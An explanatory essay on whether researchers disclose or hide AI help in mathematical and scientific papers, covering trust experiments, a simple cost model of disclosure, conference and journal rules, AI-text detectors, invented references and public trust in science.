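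*Quanta*'s half and He and Bu's 0.1% differ mostly because they counted different things. He and Bu searched papers published in every field up to early 2025 for statements about AI help with writing. The mathematics counts cover preprints from more than a year later and include any kind of AI help. By then, AI models had also become far more useful to mathematicians, so more authors had something to declare.

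None of this shows how many mathematicians hide AI help. In De Bie's sample, 85 papers had no statement about AI use, and only six had a statement that the authors had used no AI. Some of the 85 must have had nothing to declare, but De Bie thinks the declared figure probably understates actual use. For other fields, *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Piochi, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 416 researchers that put AI use in manuscripts at 37% and disclosure at 14%.

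Biologists also declare AI help more openly than He and Bu's figures would suggest. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists routinely name AlphaFold in their methods sections, and nobody thinks less of them for using it. Language models cause more anxiety because they can also suggest the idea and write the paper.

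### Experiments on the disclosure discount

The disclosure discount is how much lower people rate work because its maker declared AI help. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) measured how much people trust someone who discloses AI use, which is closely related. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who judged professors, analysts, designers, firms and others that did or didn't disclose using AI.

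Those who disclosed lost trust in every setting. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the effect sizes:

- Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure.

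Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. Telling participants about the AI beforehand didn't prevent the loss either. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly, but they still trusted the discloser less. The experiments suggest that trust fell because participants saw AI use as less legitimate, a departure from how people ought to do such work.

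Authors still have a reason to disclose, because Schilke and Reimann found that people were trusted even less when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

These experiments are only a rough guide to what a referee would do. A student who learns that a professor graded essays with AI may reasonably fear a careless grade and has no easy way to check, whereas a referee can check a proof. But a referee who has to recommend one paper in four may use any excuse to choose between them.

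No published experiment appears to have had referees judge the same mathematics paper with and without an AI statement. A conference could run one by randomly hiding the statements from half of its reviewers and comparing the scores. The nearest evidence comes from editors' decisions at AACR, where Evanko and Di Natale found that papers with AI text were rejected before peer review substantially more often, wherever the authors worked. That doesn't show that disclosure hurts a paper's chances, because most of these authors disclosed nothing and weaker papers may contain more AI text.

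*The Disclosure Tax*, a post on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI daily and recommend it to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper. They expect readers to doubt that the authors fully originated the proof, a worry that the experiments didn't test. In particular, they fear that a reader will see "AI-assisted" and assume that the model had the ideas when it only helped to carry them out. They don't expect readers to think the proof is wrong, since anyone can check it.

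The post concludes that staying silent is the rational choice for an individual author, because disclosing AI use brings no reward and a sceptical referee may penalize it. If every paper included a disclosure statement, mentioning AI would be as routine as citing software and would carry no penalty. Until then, the first people to disclose take on the risk of establishing a norm that will benefit everyone else. Jason Rute's acquaintance, who got a key thesis idea from a language model and didn't want to admit it, fits this account well.

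### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an author has used AI and can measure every gain or loss of reputation in the same units:

- d is the disclosure discount, what the author loses by declaring the help.
- s is the discount that readers apply to papers that say nothing, because they suspect AI help anyway.
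- p is the chance that someone exposes help that the author didn't declare.
- L is what the author loses if that happens.

An author who discloses loses d. One who stays silent loses s for certain and runs a risk p of losing L as well, which makes an average loss of s + p × L. Disclosing is cheaper when d is less than this, or in other words when

d − s < p × L.

Dividing both sides by L gives the smallest risk of exposure that makes honesty pay.

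| d | s | L | Disclosure pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.60 |

In the first row, readers take papers that don't mention AI help at face value, and an author who cares only about reputation will stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 15%. In the second, readers already suspect such papers, so the author has less to lose by disclosing, and a 5% chance of exposure is enough to make disclosure worthwhile. In the third, a smaller discount has the same effect.

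The last row may be the most realistic for an author who faces no formal penalty. Schilke and Reimann showed that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, but they did not show that the loss is nearly seven times as large, the figure used in the first row. If the loss is only slightly larger, disclosure is the better choice only for an author who thinks exposure is more likely than not.

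The discount on silent papers depends on how many of them readers think are hiding AI help. Suppose readers believe that 70 papers in 100 used AI and that 10 of those 70 disclose it. That leaves 90 silent papers, 60 of which are hiding AI help. Readers who can't tell which ones might mark down all 90 by two thirds of d, which with d = 3 gives the second row's s = 2. If 50 papers disclose instead, only 20 of the 50 silent papers are hiding AI help, so s falls to 1.2 and the chance of exposure must reach 9% before disclosing is the author's better choice.

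Disclosure may not spread by itself, because each author who discloses AI help makes the remaining papers look a little less likely to have used it, which helps authors who are still hiding it. But according to the Washington University post, disclosure should become easier as it becomes normal. Both could happen at once, and the outcome would depend on whether d falls faster than s. The rapid rise in disclosure in mathematics between April and November suggests that d has been falling there, although authors also had more AI help to declare.

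The values of d and L depend on a researcher's career. A professor with tenure can tell a magazine, as Ravi Vakil did, that an AI's proof revealed the structure he needed, and his d is probably close to zero. Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed graduate students and postdocs because the personal stakes are highest for them. A student who is about to apply for jobs with three papers may lose a lot if a committee credits one of them to a model, and also loses more if exposed. If both d and L double while s is zero, the threshold doesn't change, so higher stakes alone don't make young researchers more likely to hide AI help. Higher stakes do have that effect if the committee will see the declaration next month and exposure is likely to come years later, if at all.

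The calculation leaves out people who tell the truth because they think they should, and people who don't know the rules. He and Bu think both ignorance of the rules and fear of others' reactions contribute to the low disclosure rates. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasized the fear. In The Scientist, a critic named Glynn objected to describing such silence as caution and said, "I would describe it as a lie." The cause matters for policy because authors who don't know a rule need a clear question on a form, while authors who fear stigma may answer it falsely.

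During a week of reading papers, De Bie informally tested the gentlest remedy, which is to ask. For each of the 152 papers, De Bie emailed the authors a polite request to disclose AI use or state that they had used none. De Bie received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, and an arXiv editor promised to look further into the matter. Asking took De Bie a week, threatened nobody and raised neither p nor L. But authors with something to hide could ignore the email, and the test had no comparison group.

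### Rules that make silence riskier

Many rules raise L, the loss from exposure. ICMJE warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct, and COPE lists it among the grounds for retraction. But if nobody looks for offenders, p × L stays small. With s = 0 and d = 3, an author who thinks the chance of exposure is 1% would disclose only if L were more than 300, a hundred times the discount.

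The 2027 Symposium on Discrete Algorithms (SODA), a leading algorithms conference, required authors to disclose AI use, but the wording was vague and those who ignored the rule rarely faced discipline, according to Kretschmer (2026), who served on the program committee. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers he had to review were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot, but one of the others got good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages and didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance.

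A conference can raise p by running a detector. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) ran one on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review, and asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123. The organizers say they first ran several independent analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives.

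A ban on AI-written papers discourages disclosure. If a track rejects anyone who admits that a model wrote the paper, an author who has already broken the rule is certain to be rejected after disclosing it, but may escape rejection by keeping quiet if the detector misses it. A rule that permits AI help and punishes only concealment lets the same author disclose it safely.

Warnings may also lose their effect without regular checks. Evanko and Di Natale report that when AACR prohibited reviewers from using AI in late 2023, its detector found fewer AI-written reviews that quarter, but the number then began to climb again at the old pace.

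Detectors can't tell whether an idea came from a model, so a mathematician who writes up a model's construction by hand is very unlikely to be caught. arXiv's ban doesn't change this, because it applies to unchecked output rather than concealment. The model's role is more likely to come out because a coauthor mentions it or because someone else asks the model the same question. The two teams of cryptographers who got the same scheme from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had both credited it. If one team had left out the credit, the other's paper would have made the omission look odd within hours. As more people put the same open problems to the same few models, such coincidences should become more common, and the chance of being caught may rise without any new rule.

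A compulsory statement affects authors more than a general duty to disclose does, because an author who wants to hide AI use then has to write something false, and it's hard to claim afterwards to have misunderstood the question. De Bie recommends that authors who used no AI say so too, and reports that Springer will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. Once every paper has a statement, readers no longer have to guess what a missing one means. In the model, s disappears, while L rises for anyone who gives a false answer.

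The usefulness of a disclosure form depends on what it asks. Nearly everyone would answer yes to "Did you use AI?", so the answer would tell readers almost nothing. Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends, whereas the ACM dropped writing help from its rules. A form could satisfy both sides by asking about editing and ideas separately. An author who got a key lemma from a model could then no longer conceal it by truthfully disclosing only help with grammar.

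### Rules that make disclosure cheaper

The Washington University post similarly proposes that authors use one plain sentence to thank a tool for typesetting, literature searches or checking a calculation, and write a more specific one only when AI helped to shape the proof. That would protect authors from readers who think less of a paper for any mention of AI. It would matter most to people who need help writing in a second language, because Evanko and Di Natale found that researchers at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI in their text.

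Schilke and Reimann found that reframing a disclosure didn't protect the discloser's reputation, which is a reason to doubt that wording can achieve much. But they tested short statements on general audiences, and a referee in the field can tell help with a diagram from help with a theorem.

More detailed disclosure could reduce trust further. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read news articles with different kinds of AI disclosure. Trust, measured by a questionnaire and by whether readers chose to subscribe, fell only when the disclosure was detailed. Readers checked the sources more often after either kind of disclosure, and most often after a detailed one. Yet about two thirds of them said they preferred the detailed version.

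Most advice to mathematicians recommends the kind of detailed disclosure that made readers trust news writers less. De Bie wants authors to name the model, say which sections or lemmas it worked on, and specify whether it explored, proved or reviewed. Kretschmer thinks only a few of SODA's honest authors gave enough detail to make their statements useful. If mathematicians react as the news readers did, the most useful disclosures will also reduce trust the most. Extra checking is less of a problem in mathematics than it might be for a newspaper, because a correct proof will pass it and a Lean proof leaves the referee much less to check.

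That would remove the part of the discount that comes from doubts about correctness, but not the part that comes from credit. To reduce the second part, employers and journals have to value something an author still has after disclosing AI help. STOC's video and the proposed chalk talks reward people for understanding a result, whoever had the idea. An author who expects to get most of the credit for explaining a model's proof well loses little by disclosing that a model produced it. If a department cares mainly about finding original thinkers, its candidates will still have a reason to play down the model's role.

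### Stricter review for honest programmers

Some open-source programmers complain that projects ask them to disclose AI-generated code and then punish them for it, because reviewers trust their code less and examine it more strictly. Contributors who say nothing get an ordinary review. Contributors to Mathlib face the same problem with disclosure because its volunteers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code.

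Defenders of disclosure reply that programmers were expected to say when they had copied code long before language models existed, and that some licences require it. A reviewer who knows the source can better judge how much thought probably went into the code and where to look for mistakes. On this view, stricter review is the purpose of disclosure rather than a punishment, and a reviewer would want to treat the code the same way if they discovered its source later.

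Extra scrutiny is reasonable when AI code fails more often. But it makes contributors who disclose AI help wait longer than those who hide it, and the hidden AI code doesn't get the extra scrutiny. Reviewers can avoid this only by checking undeclared code just as carefully.

In the discussion thread *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a core developer of the Python language says that reviewers "have to assume every PR [pull request] is made with AI tools". He sees disclosure as a courtesy to reviewers and thinks it would be naive to read anything into silence. Speaking only for himself, he says he treats any submission as possibly hostile. He traces this habit to the xz backdoor, a 2024 case in which a trusted contributor had hidden malicious code in a widely used compression program.

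In the model, this developer has set s equal to d, so d − s is zero and even a tiny risk of exposure makes disclosure worthwhile. People who wrote every line themselves lose out, because reviewers now discount their work too. They can say they used no AI, but anyone can claim that, so it helps only if readers have some reason to believe it.

Reviewers of mathematics could adopt the same habit with less harm to honest authors, because their task is to check whether the proof is right. Assuming that a model came up with the ideas in every paper would do much more harm. It would deny credit to every student who spent years on a theorem, and no test could prove that the ideas were theirs.

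### Companies stress the AI's share and individuals play it down

For a company that sells an AI model, the discount d is negative, because the company benefits from headlines saying its model solved a famous problem. It will therefore disclose the AI's help whatever the chance of exposure, but it is tempted to leave out what people did. Google has said that its Gemini Deep Think model produced a research paper with no human intervention in the reasoning, according to The Daily Star's *When AI writes a maths paper, who is the mathematician?*. Sébastien Bubeck's message about the Navier–Stokes proof likewise left out the work OpenAI's staff did to manage the agents.

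Anthropic's public announcement of its enzyme system described a smaller role for the company's scientists than their technical report did. Both documents could be accurate and still leave readers with quite different impressions of who did the work.

Individual researchers usually gain from downplaying AI help. They can describe a month of conversation with a model as "discussions" or thank it for "proofreading", a word De Bie considers vague because it could mean checking the language or checking the mathematics. Lance Fortnow expects that if hiring committees start judging disclosures, candidates will word them carefully. The minimum spanning tree paper, however, credits the model with the main ideas. Its three authors may have had little to fear, because the problem was so famous that explaining its solution was bound to be noticed.

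So a reader can often treat a company's account as an upper limit on what the model did and an individual's account as a lower limit. This rough rule has exceptions. Levent Alpöge's note on the Riemann proof fits neither half, because he is both an Anthropic employee and a mathematician with a reputation of his own. At SODA, one team admitted in its reply to reviewers that a model had written its entire paper and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their system. Disclosing this at the start would have ruined the test, so they had a reason to hide the model's work even though they wanted to show what it could do.

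The two incentives also affect each other. When an individual names a model, its maker may get the attention, as critics of the Caltech Mathathon feared. This gives researchers another reason not to disclose AI help. Some mathematicians who replied to De Bie refused to name the model they had used. De Bie doesn't list their reasons, but an author who wants to be honest without advertising a product could reasonably write "a commercial language model". Readers would then know that the author had AI help, but they couldn't judge how capable the model was or try the same question on it.

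Some academics receive money, free use of products or early access to a new model from an AI company. They may want to please the company by praising its model and impress their department by playing down the model's help. De Bie recommends that authors always disclose such support. Medical journals have long required authors to declare payments from drug companies, and readers of a paper that praises a model have the same reason to know whether its maker supported the work.

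## Whether hidden AI contributions erode trust

Suppose a mathematician asks a model for help with a conjecture, and it proposes an odd auxiliary graph that makes the proof work. The mathematician checks every step in Lean and publishes the proof alone, claiming that the graph came from working through small cases by hand. The theorem is true and anyone can safely use it, but the journal has published a false account of how the graph was found. A hiring committee will think the author is good at inventing constructions, and a student may spend months on small cases of another problem, hoping to find a construction the same way.

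Whether hiding AI contributions erodes trust depends on what people were relying on. Readers trust that a claim is correct, that the person who signed it has the ability and honesty it suggests, and that journals, conferences and universities have good grounds for vouching for the claim and the person.

### Trust that the claim is correct

Hiding an AI's ideas does the least harm to correctness in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes its theorem whatever the paper says about where the proof came from. The risk grows when referees skim parts of a long proof without knowing to look for the kinds of mistakes models make.

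Concealment can do more damage in fields that rely on statistics. Suppose a biologist has a model propose 100 links between genes and a disease, then tests them all on the same patients. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, so about five links will pass even if none is real. If the paper presents one of them as the biologist's own hunch, it will look as if only one guess was tested. Readers who knew about the other 99 would want the link tested on a second group of patients. Researchers hid failed guesses long before language models, but models make guesses much easier to produce. If the biologist tests one suggestion on new patients, hiding its source doesn't weaken the conclusion.

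### What invented references show

No one has counted how many AI ideas researchers have left undisclosed. The best evidence that researchers use AI work without checking it comes from references, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists.

GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, ran it on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 citations that a human expert confirmed were invented. Some authors had cited "John Doe and Jane Smith", and one paper credited "Firstname Lastname". At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper.

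Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem's *Phantom References* (2026) found a much higher rate at the same conference. It counted likely failures, including real papers cited with substantially wrong author lists. GPTZero published only confirmed cases and said it had found hundreds, so its figure is better read as a minimum.

Other checks include *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which examined every paper at three language technology conferences over two years, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers computing education. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues ran the largest check, which covers medicine, for a letter to *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch summarizes it in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

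| Papers checked | Invented references | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 100 confirmed, in 51 papers (about 1%) | Shmatko and colleagues |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, 2025 | At least two likely ones in about 5% of papers | Russinovich and colleagues |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | At least one in nearly 300 papers, half of them at EMNLP 2025 | Sakai and colleagues |
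| SIGCSE TS, 2025 and 2026 | 3, then 17 | *Testing Our Foundations* |
| Biomedical papers, 2023 to February 2026 | In one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026 | Retraction Watch |

The medical figure is probably too low. According to the letter, *Fabricated citations*, the team could check only the 77% of references that had a PubMed identifier. A commenter on Retraction Watch suspected that the most blatant fakes were among the rest, and described a materials science paper outside the study with at least nine fake references. But Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, wanted more detail about the AI system that did the checking, since the team had validated it on only 500 records.

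AI isn't the only possible cause. Topaz told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the audit measured the problem but did not establish its cause, and that paper mills and weak checks at journals also contribute. He became interested after a chatbot put a false reference in a commentary he was writing. He knew that models do this and had checked his citations, but he missed it and the journal's editor caught it.

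Papers with invented references also usually contain only a few. Yin's study found that on arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. This pattern fits authors who accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all better than it fits a few people submitting wholly fabricated work.

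Researchers disagree about how much an invented reference should count against a paper's findings. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, want publishers to retract any paper that contains one. David Resnik and Topaz think it depends on what the reference was supporting. In one paper in Topaz's audit, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fake, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Resnik's position makes more sense for deciding whether a result is true, since many references only supply background, but retracting every affected paper would do more to make authors check their references.

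Counts of invented references may soon fall. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) of 28 November ran a headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If models stop inventing references, readers will lose a visible sign of unchecked AI work, even if authors check and disclose no more than before.

### Trust in the person who signs

Employers use papers to predict what someone will do next, so a hidden AI idea can mislead them even when the result is correct. A department that wants someone who can find new approaches may hire a person who is mainly good at checking them. Even if the new colleague keeps using the model and is as productive as the department expected, the department may have turned down an applicant who had their own ideas and could have used the same model.

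Hiding an AI's contribution does little harm when nobody is relying on the author's originality. A retired professor who publishes a correct lemma without mentioning a model's hint gains almost nothing from the omission. But a reader who finds out may start to doubt the professor's other statements, including the ones that are hard to check.

Reviewers already use references to judge whether authors can be trusted. A commenter on Retraction Watch, who reported finding invented references almost weekly while reviewing, kept a private list of authors and journals they no longer trusted. Such lists are hard on people who made one mistake, because they can't appeal or even know they are listed.

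Whether silence is dishonest also depends on what readers expect authors to declare, and researchers disagree about that. *Nature* surveyed about 5,000 researchers in 2025. According to the World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?*, 65% thought it acceptable for AI to write all or part of a paper and about 90% accepted it for editing or translation, but only 8% said they had used it to write a paper. Library Learning Space reported that those who had used it often hadn't disclosed it. Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* describes widespread uncertainty about which uses require disclosure. Some respondents saw AI as a neutral tool, while others compared using it to cheating. Springer Nature surveyed more than 1,000 researchers the same year, and Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026) treat disclosure as the main problem in *Researchers embrace AI. The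 disclosure gap is the challenge*.

The reported figures are mostly about using AI for writing, so they don't show how many researchers think an idea from a model must be disclosed. Someone who sincerely sees a model as a neutral tool isn't lying by not mentioning it, but readers may still feel misled.

### Retractions for undeclared AI use

Journals have begun to retract papers whose authors hid AI help, but the known cases usually involve other faults too. In May 2026 *Frontiers in Public Health* retracted a 2024 review of HIV treatment in Indonesia. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the authors admitted using generative AI without declaring it, and the article also failed the journal's standards of soundness. An ethics journal retracted a high school student's paper after finding that the student had used AI to identify sources without verifying the references, according to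 Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Both cases concern text and sources, and neither notice includes an accusation that anyone presented a model's idea as their own.

Alex Glynn, who had reported the HIV review to the journal, collects suspected cases of undeclared AI use. Glynn (2024) analysed the first 768, most of which were identified by phrases typical of chatbots. The collection will therefore rarely include authors who carefully hide AI help.

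Retracted papers show more signs of AI text than others. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) checked the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 for 12 words that language models favour. At least one of these words appeared in about 15.8% of the retracted papers, against 8.1% of the rest. The study warns against concluding that AI caused the retractions, because weaker papers may differ from others in many ways. Editors may also look harder at papers that sound like a chatbot.

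An accusation can harm someone even when an investigation does not find misconduct. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against a professor over a book that allegedly contained invented references and other signs of AI use, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

### Trust in journals, universities and science

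Hiding an AI's contribution damages trust in an institution when the institution has vouched for something false as a result. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only that the Riemann proof was correct, so a false account of who found it wouldn't have undermined their certification. A university that awards a doctorate also vouches for the student's originality, and that assurance is false if the thesis's main idea secretly came from a model.

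Peer review hasn't kept invented references out of journals. Yin's team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. If nobody checked a paper's references, readers could reasonably conclude that nobody asked where its ideas came from either.

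Institutions can repair some of the damage to trust. ACL, the computational linguistics conference, checked the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026 and found more than 100 that cited work that didn't exist. Software flagged the references, people confirmed that they were fake, and the organizers rejected the papers, which can be resubmitted through the normal process. Such checks are cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper.

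Public trust in science doesn't appear to have collapsed. Pearson's *The surprising truth about trust in science* (2026) contrasts the widespread belief in a crisis with data that suggest otherwise. In a May poll of 1,000 American adults, reported in Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026), 68% at least somewhat agreed that they trusted science and scientists, and 14% disagreed. A UK poll covered in Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026) found that respondents still viewed scientists favourably but were less sure of their integrity than before the pandemic.

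AI could further erode trust in research. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a nationally representative British survey of 1,465 people. About 77% supported public funding for research in general, but only 42% did when it involved generative AI. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust the science and the scientists less. Support for funding fell most among younger, female, politically liberal and scientifically literate respondents, so ignorance of science doesn't explain the fall.

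These respondents were reacting to AI use, whether or not scientists had been open about it, so their answers don't show how much further trust would fall if scientists concealed it. Their answers do give scientists who depend on public money a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Concealment probably reduces trust further if it is discovered, as it did in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that Americans view scientists who work on AI less favourably than scientists in general, but that finding doesn't cover researchers who secretly use AI.

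### What text detectors can find

Detectors of AI text have become much more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested several on 1,992 passages. Pangram made almost no mistakes, while open-source tools labelled up to 78% of human text as AI-written. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, the science journalist Requarth at first doubted that anyone could use detectors to judge individual texts, but corrected the article after speaking to independent computer scientists. Requarth still thinks the companies understate how often their tools fail in ordinary use.

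Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors on 495 passages that people had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt. Epoch AI then gave each model five passages by a real author and asked it to imitate the style. For scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29% of these imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Google's Gemini wrote.

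Even a very low error rate matters when an institution screens many papers. Finding no errors in 495 passages is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. If people had written all 42,152 papers submitted to arXiv in October 2026, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 250. Audits that NeurIPS cites put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would still mean up to 42 wrongly flagged papers that month.

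AI-text detectors analyze wording, so they cannot identify an idea that came from a model, such as a suggestion to try induction on the number of edges instead of the number of vertices.

| Who had the idea | Who wrote the text | What a good detector reports |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Human |
| Person | Model | AI |
| Model | Person | Human |
| Model | Model | AI |

The detector gives the wrong impression about the idea in the two middle rows. The NeurIPS organizers also found that Pangram never flagged a passage when a model had written 20% or less of it, so it could miss a short AI-written lemma in a long human paper.

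NeurIPS tried to check where ideas came from by requiring authors who appealed to provide a version history with a "pre-AI" checkpoint, showing that they had developed the paper's substance before using AI on the text. This can clear someone whose ideas were all in an early draft, but it can't show whether they had discussed the problem with a chatbot before writing that draft.

The studies of undeclared AI text therefore don't show whether undeclared AI ideas are common or rare. Researchers could estimate how many mathematicians have hidden that a main idea came from a model by using a survey that protects the people who answer. Each mathematician would privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it came up heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they had ever done this. Nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" was an admission or the result of the coin toss. But if 60% said yes, about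 50% would have done so because of the coin. The other 10% would come from the half who answered truthfully, which means that about 20% of mathematicians had hidden an idea's source.

### Whether results should be judged on their merits

Some researchers would object that hidden AI contributions don't matter if the work is good. Researchers don't disclose that they used a calculator, and mathematicians have long picked up ideas in conversation and forgotten to credit the person who suggested them. A theorem is just as useful whoever found it, and referees who know that AI contributed may reject good work out of prejudice.

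The calculator comparison works for routine help, because readers assume that authors use calculators and don't admire them for their arithmetic. But readers usually do admire an author for the main idea of a proof. If everyone came to assume that models had supplied it, hiding the models' contribution would mislead nobody, but a byline would no longer be much evidence that the person named could find ideas.

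Uncredited conversations are a closer parallel to hidden AI help, though mathematicians regard failing to thank a colleague for an important idea as a fault. A colleague can also complain or tell others what happened. A model loses nothing when an author leaves it out, but other people may. Anne Broadbent and her colleagues would have lost credit for their encryption scheme if the cryptographers who got a nearly identical one from a model hadn't recognized it. When authors don't recognize a construction, they can at least warn readers that it may have an uncredited source by saying it came from a model.

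Hidden AI help may also change who gets cited. Yin's team found that invented references on arXiv tend to credit people who are already prominent, with 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers showed signs of the same bias. If so, researchers who let a model choose their citations may be shifting credit towards famous colleagues without knowing it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says nobody can yet reliably detect inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations, which he considers a bigger problem than invented ones.

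Judging work on its merits also takes effort, and the NeurIPS organizers argue that authors who submit AI-written text leave reviewers to verify it. A Lean proof is much easier to check than a long argument in ordinary prose, which reviewers with little time judge partly by how much they trust the authors. The merits of the work are enough for deciding whether to use a theorem, but a hiring committee also has to judge the person, and historians want to know how people made discoveries.

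Concealment also distorts the evidence about AI. Someone estimating how much of the mathematics of 2026 came from models can read the companies' announcements and the statements of authors who disclosed AI contributions. If many other authors kept quiet, the estimate will be too low and will rely too heavily on claims from firms that profit from impressive results.
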